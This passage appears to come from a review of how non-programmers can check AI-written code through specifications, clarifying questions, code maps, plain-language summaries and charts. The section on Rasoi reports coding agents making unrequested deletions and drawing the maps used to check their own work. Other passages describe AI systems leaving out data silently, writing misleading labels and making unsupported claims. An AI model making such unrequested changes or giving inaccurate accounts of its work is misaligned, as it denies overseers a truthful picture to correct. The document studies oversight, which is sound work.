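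Looking through drawings after every change to a specification is tedious, so Cunha and Macedo tested whether GPT-5 could write suitable examples in advance. They gave it 43 requirements in plain English and asked for three examples that should satisfy each one and three that should violate it. Of the 258 examples, 247 (96%) were valid. They then measured how many of their students' wrong specifications such examples would catch. On average, one example of each kind missed 38% of the wrong specifications, while five of each kind missed only 6.4%, though this counts only requirements for which every example was valid.

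Nobody judged the examples by eye, so the study measures their quality but not what people would notice in them. Many students had misread "colleagues" in "a professor cannot teach colleagues" as all other professors, when it meant professors who teach a course together. GPT-5 made the same mistake in all three runs. The specification would have passed a test suite that shared its misreading.

### Rules that accept too much

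A specification can be true of every correct program and still be nearly useless, because wrong programs can satisfy it too. For example, a booking system that refuses every booking satisfies the specification "No slot ever belongs to two patients."

Lahiri describes two measures that catch this problem using only tests. A specification is *sound* for a set of tests if it accepts the correct result in every test. Its *completeness* is the share of wrong results it rejects, where the wrong results come from altering the correct ones. Other researchers swap these terms. *Verus-SpecGym* (Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues, 2026), for example, calls a specification sound if it accepts only correct results.

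Lahiri's example is a specification, written by GPT-4, for a program that finds the common elements of two lists. It requires every element of the result to be in both lists, and no element to appear twice. Expert reviewers had rated it "strong". Suppose the lists are 1, 2, 3 and 2, 3, 4, so that the correct result is 2, 3. The wrong results in this table are invented for illustration:

| Result | Correct? | GPT-4's specification | Corrected specification |
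| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2, 3 | Yes | Accepts | Accepts |
| 2, 3, 4 | No | Rejects | Rejects |
| 2, 2, 3 | No | Rejects | Rejects |
| 2 | No | Accepts | Rejects |
| Empty list | No | Accepts | Rejects |

GPT-4's specification is sound on this test, but it rejects only two of the four wrong results, so its completeness is 50%. It accepts an empty list because every element of an empty list is trivially in both lists. The corrected version also requires every element found in both lists to be in the result.

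A renderer could use this to help a non-expert by showing the manager the worst result that a rule would accept, instead of showing the rule and asking whether it looks right. The manager needs no knowledge of logic to see the problem with an empty calendar labelled "this satisfies your rule". How well the check works depends on the altered results, though, and Lahiri points out that they should resemble mistakes that people and AI systems really make.

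AI models cannot yet reliably write correct specifications on their own. Agarwal and colleagues asked six models to write specifications for 581 programming-contest problems, then tested the results on cases that included inputs contestants had designed to break each other's programs. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, succeeded on 77.8% of the problems. An AI model that judged the specifications instead missed 26% of the failures that the test cases had caught.

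### When the right question never comes up

A tool that looks for disagreement between candidate programs finds nothing if they all make the same mistake. *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence* (Richter and Papadakis, 2026) measured how often this happens by having three models write ten programs for each task in standard benchmarks. Depending on the model and benchmark, all ten programs behaved identically and wrongly on between 3% and 32% of tasks. On one benchmark with deliberately vague task descriptions, the figure was between 23% and 55%. One task asks for the largest value in a list that mixes whole numbers, decimals and text. Claude Sonnet 4.5's programs always returned the largest number of any kind, but the task's author wanted the largest whole number.

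Asking questions doesn't remove the problem. Richter and Papadakis also simulated conversations in which GPT-4.1-mini asked about differences between its programs until they all behaved alike. On one set of vague tasks, this raised the share of correct programs from 36% to 51%. In the other 49% of cases, the programs ended up agreeing on the wrong behaviour. Because the model asked only about points where its programs differed, its questions could settle a minor point and leave the main misunderstanding uncorrected. Newer models may misread fewer requests, but agreement among their programs would still be weak evidence that they had understood.

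Mitsui's remedy is to create the disagreement deliberately. An AI model lists the points that a request leaves open. For each point, it writes two throwaway programs meant to differ only there, and keeps an input only if the two programs behave differently when run on it. For a program that calculates the volume of a sphere, a radius of 3.5 doesn't distinguish the two versions. With a radius of −2, one reports an error and the other returns −33.51. One model produced a usable input that captured the intended choice for 34 of the 40 tasks, and another did so for 36.

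The model still has to identify the open point, and it may list too many. When Mitsui had a model review the task descriptions for ambiguities, it always found the planted one but typically listed seven points per review. A manager who had to settle seven questions for every small feature would soon start answering them without thinking. *CONTRA* (2026) describes a method that filters out questions whose answers wouldn't change what the program does, and a plugin that adds the method to the coding agent Claude Code. The method's effect on the people answering the questions has not yet been studied.

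Candidate programs can also disagree on inputs that a tool never tries. Barnaby and colleagues compared Socrates with older tools that choose questions from a fixed list of inputs. On tasks involving tables and structured data, the older tools ended up with the wrong program about a quarter of the time, even when a simulated user answered every question correctly. In most of these failures, the remaining candidates agreed on every listed input but differed on others. Socrates avoids this by analysing the programs' logic, which is feasible for the small specialised languages it handles. For larger programs, Lahiri notes that even generating enough candidates becomes expensive. Twenty versions of the clinic's booking system would also differ in many ways that the manager doesn't care about.

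Sometimes the user doesn't know the answer. One question in Zhong and colleagues' study was how many friends Kyle had, but the database contained two Kyles. Some participants wasted time guessing what to do, and others complained about having to add numbers like 170,115 and 50,456. Similarly, the clinic manager may not know which cancellation fees the law allows. Fakhoury and colleagues consider it essential to let users skip questions, because a wrong guess can discard every correct program.

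Statistical outputs are harder still to judge. Suppose two programs estimate the chance that a patient will miss an appointment, and for a certain group of patients one gives 10% and the other 20%. The programs disagree about every patient in the group, so each is a distinguishing input. But the manager doesn't know the true chance, and whether one patient turns up is very weak evidence of it. Even if one of the estimates is exactly right, the manager would need attendance records for about 130 patients to tell which, with a 5% risk of error either way.

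## Diagrams of code and of changes to code

Demonstrations and test cases show what a program does with particular inputs. Suppose an agent adds reminder emails to the clinic's booking system and also deletes the waiting list. In a demonstration, the manager will notice only if someone thinks to open the waiting list. A diagram of the whole program would have a box for the waiting list, and could show its removal in red without anyone running the program.

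Programmers have drawn such diagrams for decades. Software visualization, the research field that studies them, also covers animations of running programs. Its experiments have mostly measured whether a picture helps people understand code, which is not quite the same as whether it helps them catch flaws. All the participants in the studies below could program or were learning to.

### How a program becomes a map

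A tool that maps a program typically works like this:

1. It lists the program's parts. In the programming language Java, these might be classes, which are units of code that combine some data with operations on it, and packages, which are groups of classes.
2. It finds the connections, such as one class using an operation of another.
3. It groups small parts into larger ones, so that a viewer can start with a dozen boxes and open one to look inside.
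4. It gives each part a position, a size and a colour.
5. To show a change, it maps the old and the new version and colours whatever differs. Programmers call such a comparison a diff.

A tool can find the parts of a program and their connections by reading the code without running it (static analysis) or by recording what happens during a run (dynamic analysis). *A Chat Assistant for Software Exploration in a 3D Software Visualization* (Hansen, Issa and Hasselbring, 2026) describes ExplorViz, which does both. ExplorViz draws each program as a city, with packages as districts and classes as buildings, and adds yellow arcs for the calls it recorded between classes.

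Static analysis can miss a connection that forms only while the program runs, for instance when the program looks up a component's name in a settings file. Dynamic analysis misses every connection that the recorded runs didn't use, so it has the same weakness as a demonstration.

### Which flaws change the map

To judge a change from a coloured map, the overseer compares the parts that changed with the parts that should have changed. There are two kinds of mismatch:

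unrequested changes = changed parts − expected parts

missing changes = expected parts − changed parts

The minus sign means "leave out everything that is also in the second group", and connections count as parts. When the manager asks for reminder emails, the expected parts might be a new reminder box, an arrow to it from the calendar and an arrow from it to an email service. Here is how some possible flaws would look:

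| Flaw | What the map shows |
| --- | --- |
| The agent never built the reminders | No new box |
| The agent deleted the waiting list | A box marked as removed |
| The agent also rewrote the payment code | A payments box marked as modified |
| The reminder code sends patients' names to an advertising company | A new arrow to an outside service |
| Reminders go out 24 days before the appointment instead of 24 hours | Nothing unusual |
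| Two patients can still book the same slot at the same moment | Nothing unusual |

The reminder that goes out 24 days early creates no mismatch, because the reminder code was supposed to change. Its box has the right name, colour and arrows, but the code inside contains a wrong number. Zooming in doesn't help the manager much, since the most detailed level of the map is the code itself. A demonstration has the opposite strengths, because anyone watching would notice the reminder arrive early but might miss the payment changes. Petre, Blackwell and Green (1998), in *Cognitive Questions in Software Visualisation*, treat it as a general rule that a display that highlights some kinds of information is likely to obscure others.

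The manager also needs to know which changes to expect. Any clinic manager knows that reminders have nothing to do with payments. But if the map shows a change to a box called "session handler", the manager won't know whether reminders require it. The manager can see the mark, but *c*, the chance of recognising it as wrong, is close to zero.

### Experiments with software cities

The best-known experiment on such maps tested CodeCity, an earlier tool that also draws programs as cities. Each building represents a class. Its height shows how many operations the class has, its base how many data fields, and its colour how many lines of code. Wettel, Lanza and Robbes (2011), in *Software Systems as Cities*, asked 41 people questions about one of two Java programs, which had about 93,000 and 454,000 lines of code. Twenty participants worked in industry and 21 were students or academics. About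 half used CodeCity. The others used Eclipse, a standard program for writing and reading code, and an Excel sheet containing the same measurements.

CodeCity users scored 24% higher on average (5.97 points out of 8, against 4.80) and took 12% less time. The results for individual tasks vary much more. This table gives average scores between 0 and 1 for five of them:

| Task | Smaller program: Eclipse and Excel | Smaller program: CodeCity | Larger program: Eclipse and Excel | Larger program: CodeCity |
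| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Estimate how much of the program a change to one class could affect | 0.26 | 0.62 | 0.04 | 0.54 |
| Judge how widely a term is spread through the program | 0.62 | 0.98 | 0.46 | 0.75 |
| Find the three classes with the most operations | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| Find the unit tests and say how they are organised | 0.55 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| Find the three classes with the longest operations on average | 1.00 | 0.11 | 0.67 | 0.00 |

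The city diagram helped a great deal with estimating the reach of a change, the task closest to an overseer's job. Seeing the affected buildings highlighted across the city shows a viewer how widely the change spreads, which is hard to tell from a list of names.

The question about unit tests, which are small programs that check other code, shows how a map can mislead. Several classes in the larger program had "Test" in their names, but none was a unit test. Most CodeCity users relied on the names, and few checked what the classes were built on, which would have given the answer. The label on a building or box shows only what someone chose to call that part of the code. An AI could write a part called "Encryption" that encrypts nothing, and its label would still look reassuring on the map.

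How much a picture helps depends heavily on whether the questions suit it. Wettel and colleagues left the task about the longest operations out of their overall result. CodeCity users could solve it only by customising the tool in Smalltalk, a programming language that few of them knew, and 19 of the 22 scored zero. Leaving the task out is defensible, since nobody had trained them to do this. But with it included, the average score would have been about 6.03 out of 9 for CodeCity users and 5.66 for the others, and CodeCity's lead would have shrunk from 24% to about 6%.

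Cornelissen, Zaidman and van Deursen found a similar benefit for pictures of a program's recorded runs. In their experiment, one group used Eclipse alone and the other used Eclipse with EXTRAVIS, a tool that draws such recordings. On eight typical tasks, the EXTRAVIS group took 22% less time and gave 43% more correct answers.

These are careful experiments in a field that has had few of them. Wettel and colleagues complained in 2011 that researchers had tested only a few of their many visualization tools on people. A 2018 review of the field's main conferences found that 62% of the proposed tools still lacked a strong evaluation. No task in the CodeCity experiment involved finding a bug or deciding whether to accept a change, so the experiment doesn't provide a detection rate.

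### Watching is not enough

Teachers have long used animations to explain algorithms, which are step-by-step procedures for solving a problem. An animation of a sorting algorithm, for example, might show bars of different heights swapping places until they are in order. *Algorithm Visualization* (Shaffer, Cooper and colleagues, 2010) collected more than 500 of these animations and reviewed the research on whether they work. Students consistently liked them and teachers almost universally approved, but the effects on learning were mixed.

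The most thorough evidence at the time came from a 2002 meta-study by Christopher Hundhausen, Sarah Douglas and John Stasko, which compared 24 experiments. More than 40% of them found no significant effect. How students used an animation mattered more than what it showed, and animations helped when students had to take an active part.

In one experiment that Shaffer and colleagues review, students who created their own visualizations did better on a test than students who only watched. Those who only watched did slightly worse than students who heard the lecture and saw no animation. In another, students with an interactive animation system spent significantly more time on the material than students without it, but learned no more.

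Learning an algorithm for a test is different from checking an AI's work, but an overseer who glances at a coloured map and approves it is much like the students who only watched. Asking overseers to list the changes they expect before they see the map could make them take an active part. The manager would write down "reminders, calendar, email", then open the map and look for differences from the list. None of these studies tried this.

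An overseer also has to know how to read the picture. Marian Petre's *Why looking isn't always seeing* (1995) compared programs written as text with programs written as diagrams. How well people read them depended less on the format than on whether the program was laid out according to the conventions that experts expect. Petre and colleagues later described how beginners have no strategy for searching a diagram, get distracted by surface features, and assume that whatever stands out is important. In CodeCity, the tallest tower is the class with the most operations. The clinic manager might well assume that it is the most dangerous or most valuable part of the system, though it could be neither.

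According to Petre and colleagues, expert programmers often ignore visualization tools that other people have made, partly because learning what a tool is good for takes too much time. They prefer to build a small tool for the problem at hand, even if they will never use it again.

### A week with visual diffs

Coding agents have revived interest in maps of code, because agents change more code than their users want to read. In *Rasoi*, Sahni, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave 12 developers a tool that maps a program after each change by an agent and colours what the agent added, modified or removed. The map starts with the whole system and the outside services it uses, and the developer can open each box to see the parts inside. A summary counts the changed boxes and arrows. The developers, who all regularly worked with coding agents, used Rasoi on their own projects for seven days, and the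 researchers asked them daily how it had gone.

A developer working on an accessibility service for Android phones asked an agent to make it "more robust". The summary included a "−1" because the agent had removed a short warning sound without being asked. Someone watching a demonstration of the improved service could easily have missed this, since people rarely notice when a sound doesn't play.

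Another developer had asked an agent to refactor a portfolio website, which means reorganising its code without changing its behaviour. The agent was supposed to divide the code into separate modules, but Rasoi showed no new or deleted parts, even at the most detailed level. This made the developer suspicious, and the developer then ran the code and found that the agent's changes had broken it.

The study has a real example of each kind of mismatch, since the missing sound was an unrequested change and the missing modules were a missing change. A third developer, who was extending a system for testing AI models, used the map to find that the agent had not updated the scripts that load and evaluate a model. The map was less useful for questions about what happened inside the boxes. A physicist wanted to know how changing the grid in a simulation would affect the magnetic field calculations,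 and found Rasoi "a bit too macro scale" for that.

People who notice a highlighted change don't always reject it. One developer saw a highlighted module that "shouldn't have ever been changed", and talked about asking the agent to explain the change if an error appeared. Without a visible error, the developer might never ask.

After the week, 10 of the 12 developers agreed that Rasoi had made them more confident in their own understanding of the code, while only 2 agreed that it had increased their trust in the agent. Sahni and colleagues see this as the right outcome for an oversight tool, and it is better than the reverse. But the developers could have felt more confident without catching more flaws. Nobody planted flaws in the code or searched it for ones the developers had missed, so the number they missed is unknown. One developer routinely checked that a feature seemed right, inspected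 the map, revised the code if necessary and then saved the change permanently. If a wrong formula had been in an expected place, this developer would have approved it and felt more sure of having checked the code.

The study had no control group either, so, as Sahni and colleagues acknowledge, it can't show whether the same developers would have noticed as much without the map, from an ordinary list of changed files or the agent's own summary. They chose experienced developers because using Rasoi requires some understanding of how software is organised. Someone who had only used the accessibility service might have understood "warning sound removed" just as well, but the study included nobody like that.

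### Maps drawn by the agent itself

Rasoi draws its map from a file that the developers' coding agent writes, not directly from the code. Developers instruct the agent to read the code and list the parts, the connections and a short description of each. Rasoi then compares the file with the previous one. So the agent that made the change also reports what changed, as it does when it writes the notes in a Showboat document.

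An empty diff could therefore mean either that the agent didn't change the code's structure or that it changed the structure without updating the map. Rasoi could also show a change that never happened if the agent describes an unchanged part differently the second time. To make this less likely, Rasoi gives each part a permanent identifier. In the case of the warning sound, the agent's map correctly showed the agent's own deletion. This is encouraging, but Sahni and colleagues did not measure how often the maps matched the code.

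Complete diagrams of large programs are unreadable, so Rasoi deliberately shows only "primary modules" and the explicit connections between them. In the booking system, this could leave out a small helper that copies every patient's phone number into a log file, or an indirect connection, such as two parts that never call each other but write to the same database table. The agent decides which modules are primary, and a part it leaves out can't turn red when something happens to it.

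Other research on diagrams drawn by language models, which Hansen and colleagues summarise, had similarly uneven results. One system's three-dimensional graphs of the calls within small programs varied widely in quality. Another system, Code2UML, used five specialised AI agents to draw standard software diagrams of 12 code collections. It deliberately favoured important parts over complete coverage. Its diagrams had high "syntactic validity", meaning that they followed the rules of the notation, but a diagram can follow those rules and still include an arrow for a relationship that doesn't exist in the code.

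Hansen and colleagues took a more cautious approach when they added a language model to ExplorViz. ExplorViz extracts the city from the code, and the model mostly operates it, for example by highlighting a building or moving the camera when a user asks. The model can point at the wrong building, but only at one that exists. Eleven participants rated the model's explanations as largely correct, though they may have missed errors.

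The model can also add and remove buildings to propose a better structure, with mixed results. These edits change only the picture, not the code. A user who removes a risky component this way will no longer see it in the city, but the real component will keep running. The researchers also left the recorded calls out of the information that the model receives automatically, because there can be too many and they change too often. The model may therefore answer questions about a city without information about the arcs that the user can see.

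In *Towards Actionable Visualization* (2026), Merino, Ghafari and Nierstrasz consider how generative AI changes software visualization. Ten years earlier they had surveyed the field, assuming that the main difficulty was matching developers with the right existing tool. Now a developer can ask a model for a diagram that answers one question and then discard it, much as Petre's experts did with their homemade tools. This makes it practical to ask questions that used to require too much preparation, such as who wrote a part of the system and why. Merino and colleagues argue that judging a picture still takes as much effort as before, and that a generated chart can misrepresent its data just as a generated sentence can.

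The essay recommends that the language model turn a vague request into a precise specification, and that conventional software then draw the picture. Every size and colour should correspond to something measurable, and the viewer should be able to trace it back to the source. The essay reports no experiment on whether people catch more errors this way, but the division of labour makes sense. Conventional software draws the same map from the same code every time, and what it misses is at least predictable. The language model is better at writing labels, and could explain to the clinic manager that the "session handler" keeps patients logged in.

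Following a box back to the source is no use to the manager, though, since the source is code. A program could do that checking instead. Sahni and colleagues cite a technique from 1995 called the software reflexion model, in which a developer draws the structure that a program is supposed to have and a tool compares the drawing with the structure it extracts from the code. The same comparison would work for a map drawn by an AI, as long as somebody specifies which classes belong in which box:

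share of drawn arrows that are real = arrows in both maps ÷ arrows in the AI's map

coverage = arrows in both maps ÷ arrows in the extracted map

Suppose the agent's map of the booking system has 20 arrows, the extracted map has 25, and 18 appear in both. Then 90% of the agent's arrows match the extracted map, and they cover 72% of the connections that the tool found. The manager can ask about the other nine arrows: two that the tool couldn't find in the code and seven that the agent left out. Some will be harmless simplifications or gaps in the extraction, but if one of the seven leads from the patient records to an outside company, the manager will want to know why the agent left it out.

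## Plain-language accounts and charts for people who cannot read code

A map of the booking system can't reveal that reminders go out too early, because the mistake is inside one of the boxes. A description of the code in plain words can reveal it, since anyone can understand "Send a reminder 24 days before the appointment" and most clinic managers would object to it. A chart can similarly reveal mistakes in a data analysis, where the output is often a number that looks as plausible when it is wrong as when it is right.

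### Summaries and translations

The easiest way to get a plain-language account of a program is to ask an AI model for a summary. But the model may describe what the code appears meant to do rather than what it does. Khatib, Vasilescu and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens in *Using Mutation-Analysis to Examine an LLM's Ability to Summarize Code*. They made small changes that altered how programs behaved, then asked a model to explain each version in plain English. The model failed if a person comparing the two explanations couldn't tell what had changed.

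GPT-4's explanations revealed the change in 49.3% of 150 altered programs, most of them short, and GPT-5.2's did so in 85.3%. Newer models may do even better, but longer programs are harder. In a separate test, GPT-4's rate fell from 76.5% for single functions to 17.3% for programs that do several things at once, such as booking systems. The researchers didn't test GPT-5.2 on those programs.

Some of the failed explanations left out the altered detail, and others described the code incorrectly. One altered program multiplied two numbers that it should have divided, but GPT-4 still described it as dividing them. Another printed the contents of customers' shopping carts after the label "Wallet:", and GPT-4 said it printed the customers' wallet balances.

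In over 48% of the cases where GPT-5.2's explanation revealed the change, it also called the code wrong, for example by writing that it would crash. This would help the manager, who would no longer have to recognise the error. But many of these programs used standard methods with a known right answer. GPT-5.2 may be less likely to flag a wrong cancellation deadline, because there is no standard answer to how late a patient may cancel.

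The alternative to a free summary is translation by fixed rules. Software breaks the code into its grammatical parts, and a rule turns each kind of part into a certain kind of sentence. This invented example shows the difference:

| Version | Text |
| --- | --- |
| Code | `send_reminder(patient, start - timedelta(days=24))` |
| A possible summary by a model | Sends each patient a reminder shortly before the appointment. |
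| A translation by rules | Send reminder to patient at start − 24 days. |

The translation is clumsier, but the rules have no expectations about reminders, so they copy the 24 days.

Rules work especially well for database queries, because SQL has only a few kinds of clause. *Interactive Text-to-SQL Generation via Editable Step-by-Step Explanations* (Tian, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes a tool that turns each clause into a numbered step in English. A user who finds a wrong step can rewrite it, and the tool corrects that part of the query. *SQLucid* (2024) added links from the steps to the data and a view of each step's result. In its worked example, a user asks about flights in the first quarter of 2022 and finds the step "Keep the records where month is January," which leaves out February and March.

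Thirty people, half of whom had never used SQL, tried SQLucid. The AI's first query was right for 48% of the tasks, and 85% of the queries that people finished were right. People new to SQL got 5.4 of 8 tasks right on average, close to the experts' 5.9. In a follow-up, eight people did almost as well with the English steps alone as with the full tool (81.6% against 84.3%).

The 85% excludes tasks that people skipped or ran out of time for. They got about 70% of all tasks right. They also accepted a wrong query in 15% of the tasks they finished, although their average confidence was 6.4 out of 7. *Insights into Natural Language Database Query Errors* (2024), which compared several ways of handling such errors, likewise found that explanations helped non-experts more than experts, and more with spotting errors than with repairing them.

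A query takes only a few sentences to explain, but a line-by-line translation of the booking system would run to thousands, and people don't always read even short accounts. *Direct Manipulation and Natural Language Programming, Together at Last?* (2026) observed that people programming with GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant, largely ignored its plain-language summaries of its edits.

### What business users noticed in accurate accounts

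In *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code*, Virk and Liu (2025) tested what happens when the account is accurate and people do read it. They recruited ten people who worked in marketing, sales or business development and used marketing data at least monthly, but had no professional experience of programming or data science. An AI model, Llama 3.1, had written code for eight analyses of 27 weeks of sales data from a fictional television company. The tasks included choosing a model to predict sales and explaining sudden peaks.

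Instead of the code, participants read a plain-language account of the methods and results. The model drafted this account, and the researchers corrected it where necessary so that it described the code faithfully and fully. Every task included a highlighted warning that the AI often makes mistakes. Participants had to restate the AI's methods in their own words before listing any shortcomings. Each was paid $8, and the three who did best earned a $6 bonus.

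No flaw was consistently found, and many were noticed by only one person. All ten participants missed some of the flaws that Virk and Liu call safety-critical, meaning they could lead to a bad decision. For instance, when the AI looked for the best combination of prices, advertising and other factors, it never considered spending more on advertising than the company had before. Nobody objected, although noticing this required no knowledge of statistics.

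The marketing professionals were better at noticing wrong statements than missing ones. None of them named the variables that the AI should have added to its sales forecast, such as the delayed effect of advertising, and most did not object when it explained peaks in sales without considering holidays. Readers have to think of a missing step themselves, because there is no sentence to object to.

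The accounts were complete and everyone had the whole text, so when people missed a mistake that the text described, the reason must have been mainly a low *c*, the chance of recognising a flaw on seeing it. The participants found many real flaws, including technical ones, but also made some mistaken criticisms, such as that the AI should have used more data for testing its model than for training it. Every analysis contained at least one flaw, so the study can't provide a false alarm rate.

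Virk and Liu suspected that readers overlooked the AI's decisions when the answers were written in paragraphs, and couldn't picture alternatives to those decisions. They recruited 18 more people and generated new answers, this time divided into steps. For half of the tasks, each person also saw two alternatives to every step.

The clearest effect was on a pricing question. The AI had to estimate how much sales would rise at the best price between $800 and $1,200, but it tested only one price, $1,000.

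| Format of the account | People who caught the flaw |
| --- | --- |
| Paragraphs | 5 of 10 |
| Separate steps | 8 of 9 |
| Separate steps with alternatives | 4 of 9 |

Separate steps seem to have made the single price easier to notice, while adding alternatives may have made it harder to see. But the groups are small, and either difference could be due to chance. Fisher's exact test, a standard test for small samples, gives p = 0.14 for the difference between paragraphs and steps, and p = 0.13 for the effect of adding alternatives.

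On four of the eight tasks, the people who saw the alternatives found the most flaws, though most of those flaws were unrelated to the alternatives. Seeing other options may have made people think harder about the analysis in general. But many of the alternatives were technical, and some participants couldn't tell when one was better than what the AI had done.

These conditions were favourable in some ways, since managers get no warning label or bonus in their ordinary work. But Virk and Liu point out that people might notice more in data from their own business than in data about an imaginary one.

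### Questions about doubtful lines

If people overlook flaws in a complete account, software could direct them to the lines that most need checking. Yuan, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Guiding Human Validation of LLM-Generated Code via Verifiable Literate Programming*, combine this idea with translation by rules. Their method works as follows:

1. An AI model writes a program in the language Python from the user's request.
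2. Fixed rules translate most of the program into a restricted form of English in which every sentence has only one grammatical reading. Some parts, such as calls to outside software libraries, would be unreadable if translated this way. For those a model writes a short phrase, while the rules still supply the inputs and the destination of the result.
3. A model splits the request into small requirements, matches them with lines of the translation, and looks for mismatches.
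4. The user sees each doubtful line with a question about it, and can accept a suggested correction, keep the line or write a comment. The model then revises the program.
5. Once the user has approved the translation, a model checker searches for inputs that break the properties stated in it. For a sorting function, one property might be that the result contains the same elements as the original list.

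Step 3 could help with the omissions that Virk and Liu's participants overlooked. The tool prompts the user to check whether something is missing when a requirement has no matching line, and to confirm that they want any line that has no matching requirement. For the clinic, the tool might highlight "If hours_until_start < 24, reject cancellation" and prompt the user to specify whether "a day ahead" means 24 hours or midnight.

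Before testing the method on users, Yuan and colleagues checked how many bugs would be visible in the translation. They collected bugs from programs by two AI models, and two experienced programmers judged whether each one could be recognised without looking at Python details. The programmers judged that 156 of 191 bugs (82%) in code by DeepSeek V4 Flash and 169 of 203 (83%) in code by Claude Opus 4.7 could be recognised this way. Most of these bugs could be judged from one line and a few lines around it.

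These figures are estimates of *a*, the chance that a flaw leaves a mark. The programmers could see the failed tests and error messages, so they already knew something was wrong. A clinic manager reading the same lines might notice far fewer bugs. Most of the invisible bugs involved Python details, such as choosing the wrong library function or misunderstanding what it returns.

In the main evaluation, two AI models wrote programs for two sets of tasks, one general and one from finance. Between 28.7% and 73.2% of the original programs passed all their tests, depending on the model and the tasks, compared with between 65.4% and 93.5% with the method. The method also did better than three other ways of involving users, including TiCoder's questions about test cases.

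However, no people took part in this evaluation. An AI model played the user. It could answer only the questions it was asked, but it could look up every answer in the reference solution, a correct program for the task. The clinic manager has no correct booking system to consult. Tian and colleagues' work on database queries suggests how much this can matter. A simulated user who spotted every error ended up with 97.9% of queries right, while 24 real people were right on 86% of the queries they finished.

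Yuan and colleagues also tested the new method with eight real users, four of them professional programmers and four with little programming experience. Each person used it on two tasks. The share of programs that ended up correct was between the shares for the two models in the simulation, and the simulated user's answers resembled people's answers almost as closely as people's resembled each other's. These results are encouraging, but only eight of the attempts were by people with little programming experience.

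The number of questions could also become a problem, as with Mitsui's lists of ambiguities. With GPT-5.4, the method produced roughly nine questions per general task and 86 per finance task. About 45% of the finance questions led to no change in the code.

The last step depends on users approving the right properties, which is hard even for programmers. In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (Kaufman, 2026), 86 Python programmers judged AI-written properties of this kind. They accepted 74% of the correct properties but rejected only 49% of the incorrect ones, and were about equally confident in both cases. This detection rate of 49% and false alarm rate of 26% give a d′ of about 0.6, compared with 1.8 for the careful overseer in the earlier example. Adding plain-language explanations didn't help overall, and poor explanations made the programmers less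 accurate and more confident. If someone approves a wrong property, the model checker will check the program against that wrong property.

### What a plot reveals that numbers hide

Several of Virk and Liu's participants wanted to see data instead of reading about methods. A chief marketing officer complained, "There is no data or illustration to back up the results". The complaint was reasonable, because an accurate description of an analysis can still hide a problem that is obvious in a plot.

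The statistician Francis Anscombe constructed the classic example in 1973. Anscombe's quartet is four small sets of data, each with eleven pairs of numbers, *x* and *y*. In all four, the average of *x* is 9, the average of *y* is 7.50, and the correlation, which measures how closely the points follow a straight line, is about 0.816. The best-fitting line is also the same to two decimal places:

y = 3.00 + 0.50x

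Anyone who read only these numbers would think that the four sets were much alike. Their plots look completely different:

| Set | What the plot shows | Is the line a good summary? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Points scattered around a rising line | Yes |
| 2 | A smooth curve that rises and then bends down | No, the relationship isn't a straight line |
| 3 | Ten points almost exactly on a line, and one far above it | No, without that point the slope would be about 0.35 |
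| 4 | Ten points stacked at x = 8, and one far away at x = 19 | No, without that point there would be no trend to measure |

Suppose an AI tells the clinic manager that weeks with more online bookings also have more missed appointments, with a correlation of 0.816. The code may be correct and the account of it accurate, but if the plot looks like the fourth set, the whole pattern comes from one week. The manager can see this without knowing what a correlation is, and may remember what was unusual about that week, such as snow.

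A later collection, the Datasaurus dozen, has 13 sets of 142 points each. Their averages, spreads and correlations are nearly identical, but one set forms the outline of a dinosaur when plotted. Both collections are artificial, so they show that summary numbers can hide a great deal, but not how often this happens in practice. The differences are also visible because the plots show every point, and an AI often plots averages or totals instead.

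### When novices make and read charts with AI

*Vibe Visualizing* (Lee, Ward and colleagues, 2026) studied what happens when people with no training in charts or data analysis ask an AI both to make a chart and to interpret it. Twenty participants each did three tasks with ChatGPT, using data about either films or cars. One task was to find which film genres perform best for an investor. Participants had no time limit and wrote down three to five insights for each task.

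Of the 178 charts that ChatGPT made, 22 were unusable, and readers could learn little or nothing useful from another 20. Some charts failed because of errors in the code, and others because so many marks overlapped that nobody could read them. The researchers also counted smaller faults, including 70 cases of missing units and 50 of truncated axes, which can make a small difference look large. ChatGPT identified none of the 42 worst charts as a problem, though it suggested an optional improvement for 30 of them.

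The researchers also found misreadings or unsupported claims in ChatGPT's interpretations of 33 charts. It drew conclusions about film budgets from a chart that showed only return on investment, and described charts as colour-coded when they weren't. A reader could see that the colours were missing, but would find the claim about budgets harder to dismiss, because it might be true of the data even though the chart contains no evidence for it.

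The participants wrote down 11 factually incorrect insights that they hadn't copied from ChatGPT, and 10 of these came from charts with design problems. With 60 tasks and three to five insights each, the error rate was roughly 4 to 6%, lower than the state of the charts might suggest. But an insight can match its chart and still mislead if the reader doesn't know how the AI calculated the plotted values.

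Two participants ran into this problem when they each asked ChatGPT about film budgets and earnings over time. Their line charts looked almost the same in design but showed opposite trends, because ChatGPT had plotted the average per film in one and the total for all films in the other. For example, if ten films have an average budget of $20 million one year and thirty have an average of $10 million the next, the average halves while the total rises from $200 million to $300 million. Both charts would be correct, and a participant who saw only one would have no reason to suspect that the other would show the opposite trend.

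The researchers found only three attempts to verify the data or calculations in 60 sessions, although several participants said they didn't fully trust ChatGPT. Average confidence in the outputs was 3.7 out of 5, and many participants trusted a chart because it looked clear. When they noticed a problem, they often couldn't get it fixed. For example, 11 of 16 attempts to make a cluttered chart readable failed.

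Lee and colleagues also gave each participant's opening requests to Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6 for comparison. Neither produced an unusable chart, and both made fewer design errors per chart than ChatGPT had. But Claude sometimes left out data without mentioning it, and once described a "strong downward slope" in an empty chart. Better-designed charts will prevent some reader mistakes, but they won't help anyone notice when a system has left out data or chosen between averages and totals without saying so.

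### Tracing a number back to its steps

A chart or a sentence is easier to check if the reader can see how the AI got each number. *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (Law, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a manager who asks a chatbot where an online shop is losing customers. The chatbot answers that 31.3% of South African mobile users leave between filling a cart and starting to pay. The manager can't tell whether this means 31.3% of all such visitors or of those who put something in a cart, and the chatbot's code doesn't help someone who can't program.

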